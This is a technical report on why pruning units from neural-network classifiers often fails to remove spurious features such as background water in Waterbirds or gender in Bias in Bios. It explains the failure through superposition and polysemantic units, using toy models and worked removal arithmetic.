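# Polysemantic Units and Superposition as Limits on Pruning Spurious Features from Neural Networks

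## What pruning a spurious feature out of a classifier means

A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or short texts, into a fixed set of classes. A neural network learns to do this from labelled examples, and it picks up whatever helps predict the label, even properties unrelated to the task. Photographs of waterbirds usually have water in them, so a network that labels a photograph "waterbird" whenever it detects water will be right about most photographs but wrong about a duck in a forest. Water in the background is a *spurious feature*, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The shape of the bird's bill is a *legitimate feature*, one that is relevant to the task.

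Pruning is one of the simplest repairs. An engineer finds the parts of the trained network that respond to the background, switches them off and leaves the rest unchanged. How well this works depends on where the network stores information about the background and what else it stores there.

### Units, features and directions

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations, written as a vector h = (h₁, …, hₙ). Each coordinate hᵢ is a *unit*. In a plain network, a unit is one neuron. In a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, a unit is a channel, the output of one filter at every position. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses the word for both. The final step of a two-class classifier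 is usually linear. It computes a score w·h + b, with one weight wᵢ for each unit, and the sign of the score decides the class.

A feature is something about the input that the layer represents, and it need not have a unit to itself. A common working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a *direction*, a vector of length one in the same n-dimensional space, and that the activations are roughly a sum:

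h(x) ≈ c + a₁(x)d₁ + a₂(x)d₂ + …

Here c is a constant vector, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and aⱼ(x) is how much of that feature the input x contains. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to decompose the activations of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

Each coordinate of the sum corresponds to one unit. If the direction for "water" has a single nonzero entry, switching off that unit removes the water. If it has several hundred, the water is spread over several hundred units, and some of them may also have nonzero entries in the direction for "webbed feet", so switching them off affects both features. A unit that responds to several unrelated features is *polysemantic*, and Joseph and colleagues show that individual CLIP neurons often are. Some sharing is unavoidable when a layer represents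 more features than it has dimensions, a condition known as *superposition*.

### Waterbirds and Bias in Bios

Much of the evidence on spurious features comes from two datasets. Researchers know the spurious feature in both because they built the correlation into the data or labelled the feature.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 percent of landbirds appear on land. Label and background together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land,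 has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on this data in the ordinary way. It classified every training image correctly. On new images its average accuracy was 97.3 percent, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest of the four group accuracies, was only 60.0 percent. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) identifies waterbirds on land as the group on which a standard classifier fails.

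The average is high because of how it weights the groups. The test set is a *balanced set*, in which half the birds within each label are on water and half on land, so the background no longer predicts the label. But Sagawa and colleagues weight the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training data, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2 percent of that data. A classifier could get every waterbird on land wrong and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. Even an equally weighted average can be well above the accuracy in the worst group. For one standard classifier, *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) gives 98.1 percent under the training weights, 88.1 percent under equal weights and 70.7 percent in the worst group.

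Waterbirds is still in regular use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses both the original dataset and a copy with corrected labels as benchmarks. The label errors in the original are a reason not to read much into a difference of a point or two on it.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the *Bias in Bios* dataset by searching a large web crawl for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, and removed each biography's first sentence, which names the job. The task is to predict the occupation from the remaining text. Gender is a spurious feature here because many occupations are mostly male or mostly female.

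Gender is also hard to remove from the text, evidently because it reaches the classifier through many words. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" and retrained their classifiers. The classifiers still recognised members of an occupation more reliably in one gender than in the other, and the size of that gap still correlated with the share of women in the occupation. For the simplest classifier, the correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

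Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used a subset of the data for a harder test. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly and no example showed that profession was the intended label. Their balanced set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. On the balanced set, its predictions matched the person's profession 61.9 percent of the time and the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 87.4 percent of the time.

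Because the four groups are equal in size, those two figures can be used to calculate the average accuracy on each pair of groups. Let p be the accuracy on the two groups that resemble the training data and q the accuracy on the other two, male nurses and female professors. Then (p + q)/2 = 61.9 and (p + 100 − q)/2 = 87.4, which gives p = 99.3 and q = 24.5. The classifier is almost perfect when gender points to the right profession, but it still follows gender about three times in four when that leads to the wrong answer. Marks and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 24.4 percent, which is consistent with this calculation.

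### The edit

In this report, pruning means editing a trained network to change what it responds to, though the word often means shrinking a network to save computation. The engineer picks a set S of units and fixes each one at a constant for every input. The other units and all the weights stay as they were. Setting the constant to zero is called *zero ablation*, and setting it to the unit's average activation over some set of inputs is called *mean ablation*.

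The choice between mean and zero ablation matters when a unit's average activation is far from zero. Suppose a unit's activation stays between 4.5 and 5.5, averages 5, and has a weight of 2 in the final score. It adds between 9 and 11 to every score. The variation around 10 helps distinguish one input from another, while the 10 itself is a constant offset that the rest of the network adapted to during training. Mean ablation removes the variation and keeps the offset. Zero ablation removes both, so every score drops by about 10, and predictions can flip on inputs unrelated to the unwanted feature. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) states more generally that mean ablation removes the information that varies across the data and preserves what is constant.

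Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects *deletion* and *spoofing*. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which later layers may process as if it came from a different input, or which may be unlike anything they received in training. To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that does the least harm. For the median component of the language model GPT-2-small, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, that constant did 11.1 percent of the harm of zero ablation and 33.0 percent of the harm of mean ablation. Most of the damage under either standard method was therefore spoofing. The components were whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, so the percentages may not carry over to single units.

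Mean ablation can also do more damage than zero ablation, as Morcos and colleagues found in their image networks. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) could not reproduce this as a general rule. Which constant worked better depended on the activation function, the regularisation and the layer. A likely reason is that many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If such a unit outputs zero on most inputs, it rarely takes its mean value. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) applies this idea by setting each neuron to its most common value.

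The mean also depends on which images it is computed over. By the proportions above, roughly three quarters of Waterbirds training images have a land background, so a unit that tracks the background will have a training average close to its "land" value. Fixing the unit at that average will make the network classify every bird as if its background were mostly land.

In some versions of the edit, the engineer then retrains the last layer on the remaining units. If the pruned units feed directly into that layer, the choice of constant to replace them with no longer matters, because a fixed input only shifts the score and the new intercept b absorbs the shift. For units deeper in the network, the shift passes through later nonlinearities, and no intercept can undo it. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) is a recent example of the whole procedure. For each class, it compares a unit's median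 activation on misclassified inputs with its median on correctly classified ones. It sets the units where the first is higher to zero, then retrains the last layer with everything below it frozen.

Refitting the last layer after pruning makes the results harder to interpret. If the layer is refitted on biased data, it can again rely on whatever remains of the spurious feature. Refitting on balanced data may repair the classifier even without pruning. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) describes that refit alone as a powerful approach, limited mainly because the network sometimes discards key attributes before the last layer. An experiment that prunes and refits on balanced data therefore needs a control that only refits.

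### Two ways to fail

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, say that removing an unwanted concept from a network's activations should leave nothing derived from the concept and should not corrupt the features that the task needs. They proved that the removal methods they studied, which did not include pruning, can fail either requirement or both. Pruning can fail in the same two ways. *Incomplete removal* is whatever part of the spurious feature the network can still use after pruning, and *collateral damage* is the loss of legitimate features that pruning causes.

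One accuracy figure is not enough to tell them apart. Suppose two engineers each prune the biography classifier and report 75 percent accuracy on the balanced set. The first row below is derived from Marks and colleagues' figures, and the two edits are hypothetical.

| | Groups like the training data | Other two groups | Matches profession | Matches gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 99.3 | 24.5 | 61.9 | 87.4 |
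| Edit A | 100 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Edit B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 50 |

Edit A did not visibly harm the classifier's ability to identify professions, but gender still causes errors in half the cases where it conflicts with profession. Edit B removed gender along with much of what the classifier had learned about nurses and professors. Edit A therefore calls for more pruning, and edit B for less. Worst-group accuracy distinguishes these two edits, at 50 percent for A and 75 percent for B, but it can also hide which failure occurred. A classifier with 60 percent accuracy in its worst group could have 95 percent in the others, or 60 percent in every group. Telling the failures apart requires the accuracies of all the groups, or a second score such as how often the predictions match gender.

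In the simplified linear model that Zheng and colleagues analyse, their procedure leaves the weight on the spurious feature unchanged and improves the classifier by correcting the weight on the legitimate one. Higher worst-group accuracy therefore does not prove that anything has been removed. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) showed for a class of linear models that training without a spurious feature can lower accuracy even on balanced data, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that the pruned units were mixed. It also showed that such training can make the model rely more on other spurious features. These findings are most relevant to edits that end with a refit.

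Pruning can avoid both failures only if some subset of the layer's units holds the spurious feature and little else. Some results suggest that such a subset exists. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that zeroing the one, two or three neurons with the largest gradients or magnitudes affects accuracy differently across groups, and concludes that a few critical neurons memorise the spurious correlation. This shows that those neurons matter to the correlation, but they could also matter to much else.

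In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly on Waterbirds. They used an outline of the bird in every training image to score how much each unit drew on the bird and how much on the background. In a ResNet-50 with 2,048 units, they kept the 100 that drew most on the bird and trained a new linear classifier on those. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2 to 67.7 percent. The same kind of classifier reached about 83 percent with all 2,048 units and training images balanced between land and water, so the units held far more usable information about the birds than the selection recovered. In DINOv2, a newer image model, the same selection made performance worse. Darbinyan and colleagues concluded that features line up with units to some extent, but not closely enough to remove the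 background by removing units.

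## Why features and units do not line up one to one

Some units in image networks respond to things that have no apparent connection. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes findings by Dreyer and colleagues on the layer of a ResNet-50 just before the classifier, where one unit responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars, and another to both hedge mazes and toy terriers.

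We can observe that such units are polysemantic by looking at the images that activate them. Superposition is one hypothesis about the cause. It always makes some units polysemantic, but units can also be polysemantic in a layer with more units than features. The cause matters for pruning because different causes spread a feature over units in different ways.

### Storing more features than dimensions

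Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the hypothesis on networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

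h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i in the hidden layer h. Training minimises the average squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important features in orthogonal directions and drops the rest. Adding the ReLU changes this only when features are sparse, in which case the network can store more than m. With five features and two dimensions, the trained network stored two features when all five were always present. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

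Two terms explain this. For the version without a ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first term falls as the network represents more features. The second is *interference*, the false signal that one feature produces in the reading of another when their directions overlap. In a linear network, the harm from interference always equals or outweighs the benefit of representing extra features. The ReLU removes some of this interference. If only one feature is present, a feature in the opposite direction gets a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into zero, the correct value for an absent feature.

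Errors appear when two features that share a dimension are present at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, where the second and third point in opposite directions and so partly cancel. True values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 are recovered as 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

The tipping point can be calculated directly for two equally important, independent features and a single dimension. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present. Storing one feature and guessing the average for the other gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. Storing them in opposite directions, with b at zero, causes error only when both are present, and the expected error is p²/3. Storing both therefore gives a lower error when p is below 4/7, or about 57 percent. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold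 drops to 16 percent.

At the threshold, the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. They found equally sharp boundaries when they trained ten networks at each setting of sparsity and importance. In larger networks, the less important features went into superposition first.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

For features that share dimensions, Elhage and colleagues define the *dimensionality* of feature i as

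Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature orthogonal to all others has Dᵢ = 1, and a feature that the network does not store has Dᵢ = 0. Each member of an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In networks that compressed 400 equally important features into 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for groups of eight features in three dimensions.

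*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how features share dimensions with an example of five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. Each feature in the triangle has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each in the pair has 1/2, which add up to 3 across the five features, the number of dimensions.

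The total cannot exceed m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it reaches m only if every stored direction is an eigenvector of the matrix F = WWᵀ, which means F stretches the direction without turning it. Eigenvectors of F with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so the features fall into separate groups and interfere only within their own group. Ivanov and colleagues prove that features in the toy model settle into such groups once the capacity is used up. In such a network, a spurious feature would overlap only with others in its group. Nobody knows whether large trained networks come close to this limit.

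*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), by Scherlis and colleagues, treats the same quantity as a limited resource to be divided among features. Each feature receives a capacity between 0 and 1, and the best allocation is the one that lowers the loss most. When returns diminish, so that the first half of a dimension reduces a feature's error more than the second half does, giving two similar features half each lowers the loss more than giving one of them the whole dimension. According to Cui and colleagues' summary of the result, the less important features tend to be the polysemantic ones.

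"Important" here means useful for reducing the training loss. On Waterbirds, water in the background is very useful for this. The capacity account therefore suggests that a strong spurious feature may get a dimension nearly to itself, while a weak one is more likely to share. This extrapolates from the account, which assumes independent features and a network trained only to store them.

### Why a dimension of its own is not a unit of its own

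In the toy model, a feature can have a dimension of the hidden space to itself and still involve every unit. Replacing W with OW, for any rotation O, leaves the output unchanged for every input because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, but it changes the mixture of features that each hidden unit responds to. Training therefore does not favor one of these networks over another.

A layer has a *privileged basis* when the architecture singles out its coordinates, usually through a nonlinearity that acts on each one separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that the units of convolutional networks have one, and so do the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward blocks. The transformer's residual stream, the running vector that each block reads from and adds to, has none, so it makes little sense to ask what a single coordinate of it represents.

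This may help explain why keeping the most bird-related units improved Darbinyan and colleagues' ResNet-50 classifier but harmed the one built on DINOv2. The final units of a ResNet-50 come after a ReLU, while DINOv2 is a transformer whose output comes from the residual stream. But the two models also differ in training data and method, so this comparison alone cannot show that the architecture caused the different results.

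To study individual units, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, making it h = ReLU(Wx). They used ten features and five units, trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss. Features now lined up with units. When features were dense, each unit tended to hold one feature, and as sparsity increased, more units held several. The same network could contain both kinds of unit.

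They acknowledge that the hidden ReLU in this version does nothing useful for the task. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes the bias large enough to keep the units always positive, and the layer becomes linear again. They therefore built another network that had to output the absolute value of each feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), that task needs the nonlinearity, and it needs two units per feature if features don't share units.

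With 100 features and 40 units, the pattern was much the same. Dense features had their own units, and very sparse features shared units. At intermediate sparsity, the units for the most important features were usually pure, but many other units had one primary feature with a large weight and secondary features with small weights. Nearly all the strongest activations of such a unit come from its primary feature, so a researcher who looks only at the images that activate it most will mistake it for a pure unit.

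Some units in this network served mainly to correct others. One unit stored two features with unequal weights, so the first feature interfered strongly with the reading of the second, and another unit suppressed that interference. A list of the features that activate the correcting unit would not reveal this function.

### What happens to correlated features

Most of these results assume independent features, but a spurious feature is by definition correlated with a legitimate one. In the two-feature calculation, if both features are always present or absent together, the expected error with opposite directions becomes p/3. Merging the features into one direction, so that the network reads out their average for both, gives an error of only p/12.

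Merging two features can work better than storing them in opposite directions even when they are imperfectly correlated. With b at zero, it does so whenever the two appear together in more than two fifths of the inputs that contain either one. In the Waterbirds training set, about four fifths of the images with a waterbird or a water background have both. Merging would therefore work best in a network with one dimension for these two features, and no edit to that layer could then remove the water feature and keep the bird feature.

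Real layers have far more room, and Elhage and colleagues found that room changes the arrangement:

- With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the members of each pair were orthogonal to each other.
- With three pairs in two dimensions, there was no space for that, and the members of each pair lay side by side. As the features became denser, pairs merged. None merged when features were present less than about 5 percent of the time, and all had merged by about 25 percent.
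- Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

The first of these tendencies also appeared in a larger network, which represented two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. Each set formed its own nearly orthogonal basis, so almost all the overlap was between the two sets. By analogy, a classifier with enough dimensions would represent "water" as nearly orthogonal to "waterbird", and "water" would overlap with features that rarely occur with it.

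Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this picture is incomplete for realistic data. They trained the same kind of network to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. Words have many overlapping correlations, and interference between correlated words can help. For example, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually right. In 81 percent of the passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words made the network's reading of "Beatles" more accurate than it was for the word alone.

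Such overlap also requires smaller weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a direction of length about one for every feature, so the total squared weight is roughly the number of features. Exploiting shared variation requires a total of only about m. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, therefore favours clusters of related features, and so does a very narrow layer. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, clusters appeared at 200 dimensions and weakened at 800, but adding weight decay at 800 brought them back. The researchers do not fully explain when each mechanism dominates.

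For the version without a ReLU, Prieto and colleagues note that interference fits an input less well when the input's correlations differ from those in the training data. A waterbird on land is such an input. If a classifier has this geometry, water contributes to the "waterbird" reading through the angle between the water and waterbird directions, and the reading drops when the water is missing. Part of the spurious correlation would then be a property of the layer's geometry. This is an inference from a word model, and they did not test it on an image classifier.

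Correlations between features also make the arrangement of their directions more repeatable across training runs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports an experiment with ten small networks per setting, comparing the angles between class directions across runs. The similarity between runs averaged about 0.17 with uncorrelated inputs and was between 0.80 and 0.92 with correlations across all the features. So a classifier retrained on the same biased data may well end up with the same features overlapping, though possibly on different units.

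### From the toy model to a real classifier

The toy networks have to reconstruct every feature, but a classifier needs only the features that predict the label. There is no reason to expect a two-class task alone to use up the dimensions of a layer with 2,048 units. Any shortage would have to come from pretraining on a much broader collection of photographs, which is how most Waterbirds classifiers start. The correlations in that collection would then shape much of how features are arranged in the layer, and water probably predicts waterbirds less reliably there than in Waterbirds.

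Elhage and colleagues expect superposition, and the mixture of pure and polysemantic units, to carry over to real networks. They are much less sure about the geometry, such as the pentagons. This difference in confidence seems right, because a simple argument about trade-offs shows that sparse features can share dimensions, whereas the pentagons depend on equal, independent features, which no collection of photographs has.

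### Polysemantic units without superposition

The simplest alternative is that the features are orthogonal and few enough to fit, but do not point along the axes. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number* gives the example of "noun", "singular" and "animal" in a three-dimensional space. Rotating the axes makes each coordinate respond to several of these concepts, although nothing has been compressed. The paper treats polysemanticity in general as a consequence of this freedom to change coordinates. This explanation is convincing for a residual stream, but less so for the unit that responds to lipstick and wild boars, because that unit follows a ReLU, and rotating the activations before a ReLU changes what the network computes.

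A ReLU gives features an incentive to line up with individual units but does not force them to. The incentive is weak when two features rarely occur together, because mixing them over two units then rarely causes an error. Some tasks favour mixtures. The product of two inputs is xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so a network that multiplies can use units that respond to x + y and x − y. Each of these units looks polysemantic to someone looking for x and y.

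A layer may also encode a feature without using a sum of directions. For example, a single unit could take the value 1 for forest, 2 for sand and 3 for water, with no separate direction for sand. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks will mostly avoid such codes, because the next layer cannot pick out a nonlinear feature in a single step.

A unit can also look polysemantic when a layer stores a quantity and an observer looks for categories. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative position of pairs of American cities, such as whether one lies north-west of another. Two directions carried the coordinates. Removing those two directions reduced accuracy from 97.9 to 22.4 percent, while removing everything else reduced it only to 93.2 percent. A unit aligned with one of the two directions would respond to many cities, so it would look polysemantic to an observer with a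 list of city names. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out a similar problem in language models, where a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts when all the inputs share one word form, as the two senses of "bank" do.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?*, by Lecomte and colleagues, shows that polysemantic units can also arise by chance, even when there are enough units for every feature. Their toy network has a penalty on the sum of absolute activations, which gradually concentrates each feature on one unit, usually the one that matched it best at random initialization. Sometimes two features start out with the same best unit. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and one of them moves to another unit. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, and both features stay on the same unit.

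A set of n features has about n²/2 pairs. With m units, each pair has a 1/m chance of colliding, and half the collisions survive. This predicts about n²/(4m) polysemantic units. For 256 features, that is 64 with 256 units and still 4 with 4,096 units. Their experiments over this range agreed with the formula. They also found that noise in the activations can have the same effect as the penalty.

In this model each input contains only one feature, so two features that share a unit never appear in the same input. Features that often appear together would cause errors if they shared a unit, and training would favor separating them. Water is therefore more likely to share a unit with something unrelated, such as a feature left over from pretraining, than with the shape of a waterbird's bill.

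### The pattern of spread that each cause predicts

These predictions follow from the mechanisms, and for real classifiers most of them are untested.

| Cause | Units that carry the spurious feature | What else those units carry | Would rotating the axes give each feature its own unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, privileged basis | A limited set, with unequal weights | Mostly features that seldom occur with it | No |
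| Superposition, no privileged basis | Nearly all | Nearly everything | No |
| Merging of correlated features | The same units as its legitimate partner | That partner | No |
| Orthogonal features off the axes | Several, or nearly all | Other features on the same units | Yes |
| Storage of a quantity | Those that carry the quantity | Other values of the same quantity | It separates quantities, not categories |
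| Chance collision | One | One unrelated feature | No, though other units are free |

A direction that involves nearly all units can still weight them unequally. In a random direction across 2,048 units, the 250 or so largest entries hold about half of the squared length, and the other 1,800 or so units, each with a small weight, hold the rest. Ranking units by their response to the background would therefore show a clear top group even if the background's direction had no special relation to the units.

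Retraining from a different random start can help distinguish two of the causes of feature overlap, chance and correlations in the data. Overlap caused by correlations should recur, though possibly on different units, whereas a spurious feature that overlapped with another by chance should now share units with a different feature or with none.

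## How much pruning removes, and how much it leaves

When a spurious feature is spread over many units, pruning some of them removes only part of it. A short formula gives how much of the feature is removed and how much every other feature in the layer loses.

### The removal formula

Leaving out the constant, the activations are again a sum of features and their directions:

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

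Each dᵢ has length one, so its squared entries add up to one. Let dᵢⱼ be the entry of direction i on unit j. Zero ablation of a set S of units sets the entries in S to zero in every direction at once, so feature i loses this share of its squared length:

rᵢ = Σ dᵢⱼ², summed over the units j in S

Under mean ablation, the same share of the feature's variation disappears.

A later layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of h with dᵢ. If the directions are orthogonal, the reading before pruning is exactly aᵢ. Afterwards it is

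(1 − rᵢ)aᵢ − Σₖ aₖ(Σ dᵢⱼdₖⱼ)

where k runs over the other features and j over the pruned units. The first term is the feature itself, now weaker. The second is *cross-talk*, a response to other features that the reading did not have before. For two orthogonal directions, the products dᵢⱼdₖⱼ cancel across the whole layer. Pruning takes away some of those products, and the rest usually no longer cancel.

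### A two-unit illustration

In a hypothetical layer with two units, the spurious feature, water, has the direction s = (0.8, 0.6), and the legitimate feature, the bird's shape, has the direction c = (0.6, −0.8). The directions are orthogonal because their dot product, 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8, is 0.

Unit 1 carries more of the water, so an engineer prunes it. That removes 0.8² = 64 percent of the water and 0.6² = 36 percent of the bird. The surviving unit is h₂ = 0.6aₛ − 0.8a_c, where aₛ is the amount of water and a_c the amount of waterbird shape. The reading along c becomes

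−0.8h₂ = 0.64a_c − 0.48aₛ

The weight on water was 0 before the edit because unit 1 added 0.48 and unit 2 subtracted 0.48. The edit removed unit 1's contribution, so the weight is now −0.48.

| Image | Reading along c before | After pruning unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 0.16 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 0.64 |
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | −0.48 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, this reading sorted all four images correctly before pruning. After pruning, it misclassifies the waterbird on water, which is the usual kind of waterbird image. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 sorts all four correctly again, but a waterbird with twice as much water around it would score −0.32, below a landbird on land. Refitting cannot help, because any weight on unit 2 keeps water and bird in the same ratio. Projecting out the direction s instead of pruning would have removed all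 of the water and none of the bird in this example.

Suppose a biased classifier uses both features, and its score is the sum of the two readings. This puts weights of 1.4 and −0.2 on the units. After the edit, the score is −0.2h₂ = 0.16a_c − 0.12aₛ. The weight on water has gone from 1 to −0.12, although 36 percent of the water is still in the layer. Relative to the weight on the bird, it has gone from 1 to −0.75, so the classifier still depends heavily on the background, but in the opposite direction.

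### A 512-unit illustration

Now take 512 units and a spurious direction spread like a random Gaussian vector, with every entry drawn from the same normal distribution and the whole scaled to length one. The engineer prunes the units with the largest entries first. For a standard normal variable z, the entries larger than t in size hold a share of the squared length equal to

2tφ(t) + P(|z| > t)

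where φ is the normal density. The largest 10 percent of entries are those above t = 1.645, which gives 0.34 + 0.10, or 44 percent.

The table compares this feature with a concentrated one, which has 90 percent of its squared length in five units and the rest spread at random over the other 507. The last column gives the average loss to an unrelated feature with its own random direction. All the figures are illustrations, not measurements.

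| Units pruned | Removed if spread | Removed if concentrated | Lost from an unrelated feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 90% | 1% |
| 51 | 44% | 94% | 10% |
| 228 | 90% | 99% | 45% |
| 376 | 99% | 99.9% | 73% |

Removing 90 percent of the spread feature requires pruning about 45 percent of the layer, and every unrelated feature loses about 45 percent of its squared length, give or take three points. When 90 percent of the concentrated feature is removed, the others lose only about 1 percent. Going from 90 to 99 percent, however, requires pruning more than 220 further units, which is comparable to the spread case. The 1 percent figure also holds only if no legitimate feature is concentrated on the same five units.

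A later layer can make up for shorter directions with larger weights, so a loss of 45 percent does not lower accuracy by 45 points. But larger weights do not relieve the crowding that results when the surviving features share 284 units instead of 512. The typical overlap between two random directions, once rescaled to length one, rises from about 0.044 to 0.059.

Cross-talk from the water is a minor problem in this example. If a legitimate direction is orthogonal to the water direction but otherwise random, pruning the 228 units typically creates cross-talk of about 0.013, compared with 0.48 in the two-unit layer. The value is small because it is a sum of many small positive and negative products, which mostly cancel. Cross-talk is large only when a legitimate feature shares heavily weighted units with the spurious one.

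Real image networks seem to lie between the two columns. Darbinyan and colleagues applied a random rotation to their ResNet-50 activations and then selected the most bird-related coordinates as before. Worst-group accuracy was 55.8 percent with the best 300 rotated coordinates, compared with 60.2 percent with no selection and 67.7 percent with the best 100 real units. The background is therefore more concentrated on the units than on arbitrary axes. The rotation made much less difference for DINOv2.

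*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports results more favourable to pruning. It refitted the last layer of image networks twice, once to predict the spurious feature and once to predict the legitimate one. Very few units had significant weights in both fits, which the paper takes as a sign of two separate subnetworks. But a small weight shows only that a fit relied little on that unit, and the unit can still carry information about the feature that the fit predicts.

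### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula treats every unit in S alike, but the classifier gives each unit j its own weight wⱼ. Feature i contributes aᵢ times the sum of wⱼdᵢⱼ over the surviving units to a linear score. Pruning a unit with a large entry dᵢⱼ but a weight wⱼ near zero therefore barely changes the score, and pruning one of two units whose contributions cancel can increase the feature's effect.

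Nonlinearities in later layers make the effect of partial removal closer to all or nothing. Suppose a later unit outputs ReLU(reading − 0.5), and pruning lowers the reading for a water background from 1 to 0.36. The unit then outputs zero, so removing 64 percent of the feature has blocked this path completely. If the threshold were 0.2 instead, the unit would still respond to water.

**Normalisation layers** rescale what is left. Many language models use LayerNorm, which divides the running vector by a factor S proportional to its length (not to be confused with the set S of pruned units). Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the effect of ablating an attention head in the last layer on the score of the correct next word, its logit:

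Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

Here S′ is the factor after ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution. If the head pointed roughly the same way as the rest of the vector, the vector gets shorter without it, S/S′ exceeds one, and the first term amplifies the score that remains. For one head in the model Pythia-160M, this happened on every word under zero ablation and on 98.75 percent of words under mean ablation, among the 2 percent of words where the head contributed most.

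The same thing would happen in the 512-unit layer if all its units had activations of similar size. Zeroing 228 of them would shorten the vector to 74 or 75 percent of its length, so a normalisation layer would multiply the remainder by 1.34. The remaining reading of the water would rise from 0.10 to 0.13. The legitimate features would be scaled by the same factor, so their balance with the water would not change, but a fixed intercept would have less relative influence.

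*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model causes another to compensate, and Rushing and Nanda found the same for single attention heads in several model families. They call this *self-repair* and describe it as incomplete and very uneven from one word to the next. LayerNorm may account for 30 percent of it.

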